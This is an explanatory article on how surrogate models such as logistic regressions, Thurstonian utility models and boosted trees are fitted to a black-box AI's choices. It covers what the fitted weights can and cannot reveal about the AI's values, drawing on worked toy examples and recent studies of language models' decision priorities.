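# How far fitted surrogate models can explain what a black-box AI values

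## What a surrogate is and what it is asked to explain

A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to the outputs of a more complicated system so that they can read the simple model instead. In AI research, the complicated system is usually a black-box AI, which researchers study only through its inputs and outputs. Its inner workings may be a trade secret, or they may be visible but too intricate for anyone to follow. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers use "surrogate" differently, for a fast emulator of a slow computer simulation. Such an emulator can be useful even if it is as opaque as the simulation it replaces, but a surrogate for an AI is useful only if a person can read it.

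Suppose a hospital wants to know how an AI weighs the merits of medical plans. Its researchers show the AI several hundred pairs of plans, with each plan rated low, medium or high on effectiveness, safety and affordability, and the AI picks one plan from each pair. The researchers then fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for choices between two options, which assigns a weight to each of the three properties. The weights are 1.2 for safety, 0.8 for effectiveness and 0.3 for affordability. The researchers plot them in a bar chart titled "Safety matters most".

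These weights act on the log-odds of a choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of picking one plan to the probability of picking the other. If plan A is one level safer than plan B, while B is one level more effective and equally affordable, the log-odds in favour of A are 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the AI picks A with a probability of about 60%. If B is instead one level more affordable and equally effective, the log-odds are 0.9 and the probability is about 71%.

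The hospital and its numbers are invented, but several groups published studies of this kind in 2026. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave language models pairs of drug profiles that listed efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices. For GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, efficacy ranked first and safety second. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, had 12 language models choose between two defensible recommendations in each of 50 clinical dilemmas, and converted the regression weights into a profile of "value priorities" over autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a related regression and expresses the weights in Hong Kong dollars, as the price a model would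 pay for each feature of an option.

A surrogate's attributes are the properties it takes as inputs. Researchers choose them, and the AI may not have seen them in that form. Freedman and Toni included theirs in the prompt. The models that Chandak and colleagues studied read a clinical story, and only the surrogate received tags recording whether each recommendation promotes, violates or does not affect each of the four values. When eight physicians tagged the cases afresh, pairs of physicians agreed on average on 59% of the tags. Most disagreements were about whether a recommendation affected a value at all, and few were about whether it promoted or violated that value. A weight on "autonomy" in such a study is therefore a weight on someone's judgement of where autonomy is at stake.

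An attribution is a number that measures how much an attribute contributed to one choice or to choices in general. In a logistic regression, an attribute's contribution to one choice is its weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute, so in the hospital's model, safety contributes 2.4 in favor of a plan that is two levels safer. For surrogates that do not simply add up their inputs, researchers often use Shapley values, which average an attribute's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the attributes.

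### A rule small enough to print in full

Nobody knows the right attribution for a real AI in advance, so it is hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. A toy AI with a known rule helps. The one used here evaluates a single plan and approves it when the plan meets at least two of three conditions: it is effective, it is safe, and it is cheap.

| Effective | Safe | Cheap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
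| no | no | no | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | reject |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

The table is the AI's whole decision policy, the rule that maps situations to choices. The AI approves three of the four safe plans and one of the four unsafe plans. If all eight plans are equally common, safety raises the approval rate from 25% to 75%. This average difference of 50 percentage points is the main effect of safety. Effectiveness and cheapness have the same main effect because the rule treats all three conditions alike.

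No individual plan shows an effect of 50 percentage points, however. Safety determines whether a plan that is effective but expensive is approved, but it makes no difference to a plan that is both effective and cheap, or to one that is neither. When the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another in this way, the attributes interact. Whether they interact can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. If a plan scores one point for each condition it meets and is approved with two or more, the decisions match the table, yet safety always adds one point to the score, whatever the other conditions are. The attributes therefore interact in their effect on approval but not in their effect on the score.

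### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate approximates the AI across all the cases of interest, as the hospital's regression does, while a local surrogate approximates it only for cases similar to one particular case. The two can differ sharply without either being wrong.

The artificial AI approves a plan that is effective and cheap but unsafe. It rejects the plan if it becomes either ineffective or expensive, but still approves it if it becomes safe. A linear surrogate fitted to these four cases gives equal weight to effectiveness and cheapness and zero weight to safety, whereas one fitted to the full table weights all three conditions equally. Safety therefore matters as much as each of the other conditions to this AI's decisions in general, although it had no bearing on its decision about this plan.

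Surrogates for AI go back at least to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried neural networks as black boxes and grew decision trees to imitate them. The trees' branches could take the same "at least two of these three" form as the rule above. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a local method that makes many altered copies of one case, records the black box's output on each, and fits a small linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one additive form. It also proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values because they are the only attributions of that form that satisfy three conditions Lundberg and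 Lee considered desirable.

These methods can reveal flaws that an accuracy score does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. The attributions showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared almost exclusively in the atheism messages in the training data.

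LIME drew its numbers from the classifier itself. Researchers who already have a global surrogate can instead compute attributions from the surrogate, without querying the AI again. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, did this with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 20,000 simulated patients, fitted a linear regression to the answers, and applied SHAP to the regression. The regressions ran roughly 900 to 2,100 times faster than the language models. But the resulting attributions describe the regression, and they explain GPT-4 only to the extent that the regression behaves like GPT-4. In one respect it did not, because the language models' estimates clustered around particular values while the regressions gave smooth distributions. Han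 and colleagues count the smoothness as an advantage, and it may well be one for a doctor who wants a risk estimate. But the clustering is part of how GPT-4 makes its estimates, so a surrogate that smooths it away gives an incomplete explanation of them.

### Four claims behind one chart

"Safety matters most" is therefore an ambiguous title for the hospital's chart. A reader could take it to support any of these claims:

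1. The surrogate relies on safety.
2. The AI's choices depend on safety in the cases that the researchers tested.
3. The AI's choices would depend on safety in other cases too.
4. The AI values safety.

They run from weak to strong, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

A surrogate's weights are enough to establish which attributes the surrogate relies on, but not which ones the AI relies on. This is true even if the surrogate has high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the AI's. *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that a surrogate with perfect fidelity may still use entirely different attributes from the black box, provided that the two sets of attributes are correlated.

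COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear surrogate could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. ProPublica's surrogate therefore could not show whether COMPAS depends on race.

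Suppose the AI follows the two-of-three rule, but every safe plan in the researchers' sample happens to be cheap and every unsafe plan expensive. Only four of the eight rows can then occur, and in those four the surrogates "approve if safe" and "approve if cheap" both match the AI every time. A chart of the first surrogate would attribute every decision to safety, and a chart of the second would attribute every decision to cost. Neither would show effectiveness, which counts for just as much in the actual rule.

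Cases in which safety changes but cost does not are missing here. Researchers can supply them by changing one attribute in the AI's input and observing whether the choice changes, or by drawing the attributes independently of one another. Han and colleagues used the second method when they asked the same three models to estimate kidney function in simulated patients. They assigned race at random, separately from age, sex and creatinine level. In their regression, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for White patients. Because race was assigned at random, that figure is good evidence about GPT-4 in those cases as well as about the regression.

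Over the full table, though, "approve if safe" matches the AI's decisions on only six of the eight rows. It disagrees with the AI on the plan whose only merit is safety and on the plan that lacks only safety. Testing the surrogate on cases kept out of the fitting would not reveal either error if those cases came from the same lopsided sample.

Language models also seem to weigh things differently in different kinds of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that preferences estimated from dedicated questionnaire-style tasks put more weight on the partner's payoff and on environmental outcomes than preferences estimated from strategic games. Different estimated preferences can still lead to the same action, so the discrepancy need not show up in every game, but it is a reason to test a set of weights before applying it in another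 setting. Freedman and Toni do not claim that the priorities they recovered extend beyond a small class of synthetic paired choices.

Even a complete and correct description of an AI's decision policy would not establish what the AI values. An AI's values are what it is disposed to promote or protect across situations, as distinct from its beliefs and its mistakes, and a weight on safety may reflect any of the three. Freedman and Toni's prompt told the models to choose the drug that would best improve a patient's outcome over five years. Because the prompt set the goal, a large weight on safety could mean only that the model believes safer drugs lead to better outcomes. Chandak and colleagues told their models to answer as an experienced physician, so the resulting profiles may partly reflect what the models believe experienced physicians are like.

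Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the step from choices to values more directly. They used the pairwise choices of seven language models to fit rankings of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks as competition entries, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A model that wanted its top-ranked outcomes would presumably write better for them than for its low-ranked ones. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the high-ranked version 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models did have room to improve, since work produced after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons. At least some promised consequences also affected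 how well the models wrote, since work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. This counts against the objection that the models never believed in the sponsor's money.

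## Fitting a surrogate to an AI's choices

The way researchers collect an AI's choices largely determines how much a surrogate's weights can reveal about it. Researchers usually choose attributes, combine them into options, vary the attribute levels and the order of presentation, put each choice to the AI several times, fit the surrogate, and test it on choices not used to fit it. Freedman and Toni's study of drug choices follows all these steps and describes them in enough detail to retrace.

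### Building the choices

Freedman and Toni described every option by four attributes, each low, medium or high. They used this structure for the drug problems and also for public policies (effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation) and software (capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability). They chose attributes and goals that are open to interpretation so that no trade-off would have an obviously correct answer.

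*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 attributes to study how 21 language models judge which of two written responses is better. The researchers could not assign a written response a level of clarity, so they used 182.7 million queries to ask each model, one attribute at a time, which response had more of it. The resulting weight on clarity is therefore a weight on what that model judges to be clear. Freedman and Toni's approach needs far fewer queries and specifies the level of each attribute exactly, but it can only reveal priorities among its four attributes.

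Four attributes at three levels give 81 possible drug profiles. Freedman and Toni sampled pairs of profiles to make 400 training problems and 100 test problems, and kept a pair only if each drug beat the other on at least one attribute. Choices between such pairs show how much of one attribute the AI will give up for another. If one drug is at least as good on every attribute, the choice shows only whether the AI prefers more of a good thing. If all levels are equally likely and independent, the filter removes about 38% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, an advantage on one attribute tends to come with a disadvantage on another (a weak correlation of about −0.19). A regression can allow for this, but a simple count of how often the safer drug wins cannot.

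They then wrote four versions of each problem, using two attribute orders and swapping which profile was option A within each order. The orders came from a set of four in which every attribute appears once in each position.

These precautions are needed because language models often respond to the form of a question. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between pairs of baby names, numbers and fictional cities, presenting every pair in both orders and with 50 similar wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini picked the first city only 39% of the time. When one wording asked which option the model would put first, the answer was mostly the name that came first in the alphabet. If a hospital always listed the safer plan first, a model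 with Haiku's habit could appear to put great weight on safety even if safety had no effect on its choices.

Language models also generate their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. Freedman and Toni ran each prompt three times. Three runs are too few to tell much about a single prompt, since an AI that picks A 60% of the time will pick it on all three runs in 22% of cases. But the regression pools many prompts. It had 4,800 training choices for each subject and each AI, from 400 problems in four versions, each run three times. The AIs were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with little or no reasoning and another with more, for eight settings in all.

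None of the 100 test problems is a version of a training problem. The four versions of each problem are nearly identical, so if researchers instead set aside responses at random, almost every test case would have a close copy in the training data. Accurate predictions would then be little evidence that the surrogate can predict new choices.

### What randomising can and cannot do

When researchers set each attribute independently of the others, a plan's safety is unrelated to its cost. If the AI then picks safer plans more often, the safety rating must be the reason, because the safer plans are on average the same as the others in every other attribute the researchers varied.

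Blumer and colleagues could not randomise in this way, because a name comes with its spelling, sound and popularity attached. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, names more common among babies born in 2020 won 72% of their comparisons, and names more common among babies born in 2000 won 69%. The two groups presumably overlap a lot, so the win rates alone don't show which kind of popularity matters, or whether a third feature explains both. Blumer and colleagues therefore also fitted a logistic regression to all the features together, but they warn that a regression may move weight from one feature to a highly correlated one that predicts the choices better.

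Randomising helps only with attributes that vary. If the two plans in every pair protect patients' privacy equally well, or the prompts never mention privacy, the difference between the plans on privacy is always zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. Privacy weights of 0 and 50 therefore predict exactly the same choices. Privacy is missing from the hospital's bar chart only because nobody tested it, and the data cannot show whether the AI ignores privacy or would put it above everything else.

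Finding that an attribute has almost no influence is much more informative if the attribute varied. Freedman and Toni made two control versions of the drug problems, replacing durability with the symmetry of the packaging in one and the thickness of the label's border in the other. According to the surrogates, packaging symmetry was the leading reason for 1.6% of test choices and border thickness for 1.1%. This is good evidence that packaging had little influence on the models' drug choices. No drug profile listed a price, so the study provides no evidence about price.

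An AI may also guess at details the prompt leaves out. If it assumes that highly effective drugs are expensive, part of its response to high efficacy is a response to the assumed cost. Random assignment cannot prevent this, because the association is in the AI and not in the sample.

The weights also depend on how far apart the chosen levels are, because each weight measures the effect of moving up one level. A hospital that rated its plans from "fairly safe" to "very safe" would probably find a smaller weight on safety than one whose scale started at "often fatal", even if both studied the same AI.

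Finally, independent draws can produce cases that hardly ever occur. Han and colleagues gave each of their 20 cardiovascular risk factors its own probability distribution, including systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which tend to rise together in real patients. *ReShap* (2026) instead fits its surrogates to the states that a reinforcement learning agent actually encounters, which makes them relevant to the agent's normal work. But if two attributes always move together in those states, the surrogate cannot separate their effects, a problem that independent draws avoid.

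### From choices to weights

Freedman and Toni coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and subtracted option B's level from option A's. The difference on each attribute, d, therefore runs from −2 to 2. Their surrogate is

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where β₁ to β₄ are the weights on the four attributes. The intercept, β₀, represents any tendency to choose A whatever the options are. An intercept of 1.5, for example, would make an AI choose A 82% of the time when the options are equally good. The fitting procedure searches for the five numbers that make the recorded choices most probable, and Freedman and Toni ran it separately for each subject and each model setting.

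Freedman and Toni name a "revealed driver" for each choice, which is the attribute whose contribution most strongly supports the option the surrogate predicts. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute. For example, the hospital's surrogate might compare two plans, where plan A is two levels more effective and one level more affordable than plan B, but one level less safe.

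| Attribute | Weight | Difference (A − B) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Effectiveness | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Affordability | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.7 |

With no intercept, the log-odds are 0.7, so the surrogate predicts A with a probability of 67%. The revealed driver is effectiveness, even though safety has the largest weight. If the AI picks B instead, effectiveness is an odd explanation of its choice, because effectiveness counted against B. For some of their analyses, Freedman and Toni therefore look for the attribute that most favours the option the AI chose, which here would be safety. They call the surrogate an "operational reconstruction" of the decision, not direct access to the truth about it.

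The formula also gives a step from low to medium safety the same weight as a step from medium to high. If an AI rejected any drug with low safety but was otherwise indifferent to safety, the regression would give safety a moderate weight, too small for the drugs the AI rejects and too large for all the others. Freedman and Toni also tried two surrogates that were more flexible and predicted about as well, but both still use only the differences between options, so they could not represent this rule exactly.

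### Large weights or consistent choices

When we fit the same regression to two AIs, the one with the larger safety weight does not necessarily put more importance on safety. Suppose one AI has weights of 1 for safety and 0.5 for effectiveness, and another has weights of 2 and 1. Their probabilities of choosing option A are as follows.

| Options | Weights 1 and 0.5 | Weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
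| A is one level safer | 73% | 88% |
| A is one level more effective | 62% | 73% |
| A is one level safer, B is one level more effective | 62% | 73% |
| A is one level safer, B is two levels more effective | 50% | 50% |

Both AIs treat one level of safety as worth two levels of effectiveness, and both are indifferent when the options offer exactly that trade. They differ only in how consistently they choose the option that is better at this exchange rate.

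A logistic regression treats the AI as if it adds up the weighted attributes of each option, then picks the higher total after a random error shifts the comparison. Doubling all the weights and the size of the error together does not change the probability of any choice, so we can estimate only the ratio of the weights to the error from the AI's choices. The regression expresses this ratio by fixing the error at a standard size.

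With language models, a user can produce this effect by changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between any two possible next words. If a model answers directly with "A" or "B", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns fitted weights of 1 and 0.5 into 2 and 1, even though the model's priorities have not changed.

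The error also includes the effects of anything the surrogate leaves out. If an AI responds to the wording of the prompt, or to an attribute that the researchers did not record, its choices look less consistent and all its weights tend to shrink. If an AI is perfectly consistent, like the toy AI that approves any plan meeting two of three conditions, larger weights always fit better because they push the predicted probabilities closer to 0% and 100%, so no finite set of weights is best. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights to solve this problem. The penalty then partly determines the size of the weights, which is another reason not to compare them between AIs.

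Ratios of weights avoid the problem because the size of the error cancels out. The study that expressed weights in Hong Kong dollars used such ratios, dividing each feature's weight by the weight on money to get the price a model would pay for that feature. The size of the error also cancels out when each weight is expressed as a share of the total. For Qwen3-14B choosing policies without reasoning, Freedman and Toni report weight shares of 40% for effectiveness, 22% each for compliance and safety, and 16% for ease of implementation. Correlations between sets of weights don't depend on the weights' overall size either. Cao and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between different judges' weights, while weights estimated for a single judge from separate halves of the data agreed very closely (a corrected reliability of 0.91 or more). The judges therefore seem to have different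 priorities, not just different levels of consistency.

The problem is much less serious when the AI gives a number rather than a choice. Han and colleagues asked AI models for cardiovascular risk estimates and found that the coefficient for waist-hip ratio was 9.3 times larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for GPT-4. One can compare these coefficients directly because both are in the units of the risk estimate, and random scatter in the answers would make them less precise but would not systematically shrink them.

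### Average marginal component effects

Many studies of moral choices report changes in probability instead of weights. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute is the difference it makes to the probability that an option is chosen, averaged over all the combinations of the other attributes:

AMCE of safety = average of [P(chosen if safe) − P(chosen if unsafe)]

The measure is best known from the Moral Machine experiment, in which 2.3 million people made almost 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the example of a global AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young, meaning people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a younger person than an older one.

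An AMCE is easy to understand, but it depends on which cases the average covers. For the toy AI, the AMCE of safety is the same as its main effect. Safety changes the decision only when a plan meets exactly one of the other two conditions. If all eight kinds of plan are equally common, this is true of half of them, and the AMCE is 50 percentage points. If 90% of plans are effective and 90% are cheap, independently of each other, it is true of only 18%, and the AMCE falls to 18 points even though the AI's decision policy is the same.

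In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) calculated AMCEs for 75 language model configurations. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status and the number of people at risk, and most models judged 10,000 of them. Takemoto then measured the distance between each model's nine AMCEs and those of the human participants. This distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size.

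Larger models' closer match to people could partly reflect more consistent answers rather than more similar moral priorities. Random answers pull every AMCE towards zero, so a small model with perfectly human priorities would still be far from the human figures if it often answered at random. A model can also be too consistent to match the human figures, because they average over millions of people who disagree with one another.

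Even a close match between AMCEs does not show how an AI combines the attributes. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested whether language models could replace human participants in such experiments. The models reproduced people's preferences for each attribute separately fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce which combinations of attributes people chose or what individual people chose.

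### Utilities for whole outcomes

A surrogate does not have to use attributes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Because 500 events make almost 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones, and they presented each pair in both orders.

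They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. Each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around a mean, μ, with a standard deviation, σ. The AI prefers whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x has a mean one unit higher than y and both standard deviations are 1, the AI prefers x 76% of the time.

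A single utility scale makes sense only if the AI's preferences do not form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability of a cycle in either direction. For the largest models it was below 1%. An AI that chose by tossing a coin would produce cycles in 25% of cases, so the largest models' choices come close to a consistent ranking. A consistent ranking can still have little influence on what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman fitted the same kind of surrogate, and the resulting rankings failed to predict how well language models wrote.

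These utilities also do not explain the model's preferences. If the parrot scores higher than property rights for AIs, researchers cannot tell from the scores whether the model favours animals, dislikes legal change, or prefers events that affect only one person. To find out, they would have to compare outcomes that differ in one respect at a time, which amounts to describing outcomes by their attributes again.

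The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale by convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for instance, sets every standard deviation to 1 and estimates only the means, from 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. Under that convention, a model that chooses more consistently will have utilities that are further apart, even if it ranks the items the same way.

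The Thurstonian model is closely related to the regression on attributes. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) explains that replacing the Thurstonian model's bell curve with a logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring x to y are the difference between their scores. If each score is a weighted sum of attributes, the result is Freedman and Toni's regression without the intercept. The practical difference is that the regression has fewer quantities to estimate. Mazeika and colleagues needed a mean and a standard deviation for each of 500 outcomes and could not score a new outcome without collecting more choices. Freedman and Toni needed only four weights and an intercept to predict a choice between any two of their 81 profiles.

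### Comparing an AI with an organisation

Sometimes researchers want to know whether an AI weighs things as a particular person or institution does. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced for studying human judgement, is suited to this. It represents a judgement, J, as a weighted sum of observable cues:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

To compare two decision-makers, researchers fit the same equation to each and compare the weights. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses cosine similarity, which treats each set of weights as a vector. It multiplies the two weights for each cue, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The overall size of the weights makes no difference, so (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) have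 a similarity of 1. Similarity can be high even when two sets of weights rank the cues in opposite orders. For example, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a similarity of 0.8.

Weller and Barkett applied this to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no cues, such as whether there were problems with delay or access to counsel, and asked ten language models to decide the cases. Similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither a model's price nor its performance on general benchmarks predicted its similarity to the court.

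The target of this comparison is itself a surrogate, a regression fitted to the court's decisions, and it is not very accurate. Given one case in which the court found a violation and one in which it did not, the regression ranks them correctly about 71% of the time. The cases are real, so the cues were not randomised and may well be correlated. GPT-5.4-mini coded the cues from the case texts, which might have raised its own score, although Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that the method misses any cue they did not code and any interaction between cues.

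A second experiment, on German consumer credit, shows that two models can have nearly the same similarity score and still make very different choices. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 both scored almost exactly zero on similarity to the lender, but GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of the applicants as good risks and DeepSeek-v3.2 only 5.5%.

### Boosted trees

All the formulas above assume that attributes, where they appear, simply add up. Boosted trees do not. The method starts with a small decision tree that makes rough predictions, fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on. The surrogate's output is the sum over all the trees, each scaled down so that no single tree dominates:

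log-odds of choosing A = F₀ + η(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ)

Here F₀ is a starting value, η is the scaling factor and each T is the output of one tree. If the inputs include the levels of both options, not just the differences between them, a tree can represent the AI that rejects any drug with low safety. The depth of the trees limits how many attributes can interact. A tree of depth one can use only one attribute, while a tree of depth four can combine up to four.

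For a related problem, *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) fitted 200 trees of depth four to predict whether an expression would survive a round trip through a pair of language models. The trees predicted 88.1% of held-out results correctly, compared with 87.8% for always predicting failure. The paper concedes that the improvement is modest and argues that the trees are valuable for their attributions. Accuracy can understate what a model has learned when one result is so common, but a margin of 0.3 percentage points is a weak basis for conclusions about why language models succeed or fail.

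Boosted trees are a surrogate for an AI only if researchers fit them to the AI's own outputs. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, as alternative ways of doing the same financial classification task. The two agreed on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down only 50–60% of the time, little better than chance. An explanation of the LightGBM model would therefore have been a poor guide to the language models.

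Boosted trees are flexible but hard to read. Two hundred trees of depth four can have 3,200 end points in total, too many to read the way one reads four weights. Researchers therefore summarise the trees with Shapley values, which an algorithm called TreeSHAP can calculate exactly and quickly. The values are exact only for the trees. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) notes that, for its own boosted-tree surrogate, the remaining error depends on how well the trees match the original system on cases outside the training data.

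## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches the AI

Researchers usually compute a surrogate's fidelity as they would compute accuracy on a stated set of cases, but they compare its answers with the AI's instead of the correct ones. If the AI approves a dangerous plan, a faithful surrogate approves it too. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes the black box in this role as an "oracle".

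### Agreement on held-out choices

The simplest measure is how often the surrogate and the AI pick the same option on held-out choices. Freedman and Toni report 80.4% for their regressions. That number means little without a comparison, so they also scored two rules that need no fitting. One picks the option with the higher equally weighted sum of levels, and the other picks the option that is better on more attributes.

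| Subject | Counting advantages | Equal weights | Fitted surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 62.4% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| Policy | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.2% |
| Software | 63.9% | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| All three | 63.4% | 69.2% | 80.4% |

Assuming only that the AI likes high ratings is therefore enough to achieve most of the surrogate's success. The fitted weights add about 11 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from breaking ties. If all attribute levels are equally likely, the two options have the same total in about a quarter of these problems, and the equal-weights rule can only guess between them. But the gain can't all come from ties. To score 69.2% overall, the equal-weights rule must be right on about 76% of the problems without ties. A surrogate that did no better on those problems would need to be right on almost 95% of the ties to gain those 11 points.

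The AI's own randomness limits how often a surrogate can agree with it. If an AI picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time when given the same prompt repeatedly, the best a surrogate can do is always predict A, which is right 80% of the time. A perfect copy of the AI, making its own random choices, would agree with the original only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), when both picked A or both picked B.

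We can use this to roughly estimate the ceiling for Freedman and Toni's surrogates. They collected twelve answers to each test problem by running four versions of the prompt three times each, and two answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time. If the AI's answers split the same way on every problem, the split would be about 84/16, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. If the split varies between problems, the average ceiling is lower. A surrogate that makes the same prediction for all four versions of a problem can therefore agree with the AI at most about 84% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 73.3% figure corresponds to ceilings between 80% and 87%.

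So 80.4% is much better than it looks, because the surrogate closes about three quarters of the gap between the equal-weights rule's score and the ceiling, and possibly more. Freedman and Toni also compared the surrogate's prediction with the AI's most common answer to each problem, which removes much of the randomness. The two matched on 87.0% of problems. The AI was presumably close to indifferent on many of the others.

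Agreement ranged from 64.6% for Ministral-3-14B, using more reasoning to choose software, to 89.0% for GPT-5-mini, using more reasoning to choose policies. Ministral's low score could mean that it follows a rule the regression cannot represent, or that it answers more erratically. To tell these apart, researchers need each model's ceiling, the highest agreement a surrogate could reach given how inconsistently the model answers. Freedman and Toni's results make this possible for two models on another problem, choosing a plan to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. GPT-5-mini's answers agreed with each other 82.2% of the time, which puts the ceiling at about 90%, and the surrogate reached 84.7%. For Qwen3-14B, the ceiling is about 93%, and the surrogate reached 89.0%.

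Fitting a more flexible surrogate is another way to look for structure that the simple regression missed. Freedman and Toni tried two, one of which estimates a separate probability for each combination of attribute differences and so can, in principle, represent any interaction between them. It agreed with the AI on 80.6% of choices, hardly more than the simple regression. This is weaker evidence against interactions than it seems, because there are 464 possible combinations and only 400 training problems. Where the surrogate had little or no data for a combination, it used a formula that adds up the attributes.

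### Scoring probabilities

Agreement doesn't account for how confident the surrogate is. Suppose the AI picks A 60% of the time. One surrogate gives A a probability of 60% and another gives it 95%. Both predict A, so both agree with the AI on 60% of its choices, even though the second greatly overestimates how often the AI picks A.

Log-likelihood does separate them. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gave to the option the AI chose, and values closer to zero are better. The first surrogate scores −0.67 and the second −1.23. A surrogate that gave every option 50% would score −0.69, so the second, overconfident surrogate is worse than a coin toss. However, a log-likelihood is hard to interpret alone, because every surrogate scores poorly when the AI's choices are erratic.

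With squared error, we can separate the surrogate's failings from the AI's randomness exactly. If the AI picks A with probability f and the surrogate gives A a probability of g, the expected squared difference between g and the AI's choice (counting A as 1 and B as 0) is

(g − f)² + f(1 − f)

The second term is the AI's randomness, which no surrogate can remove. For an 80/20 choice it is 0.16. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the first term as a measure of fidelity and turns it into a skill score by comparing it with a baseline:

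skill = 1 − (surrogate's average squared error) / (baseline's average squared error)

Both errors are squared differences between predicted and actual probabilities, (g − f)². A skill of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse than the baseline.

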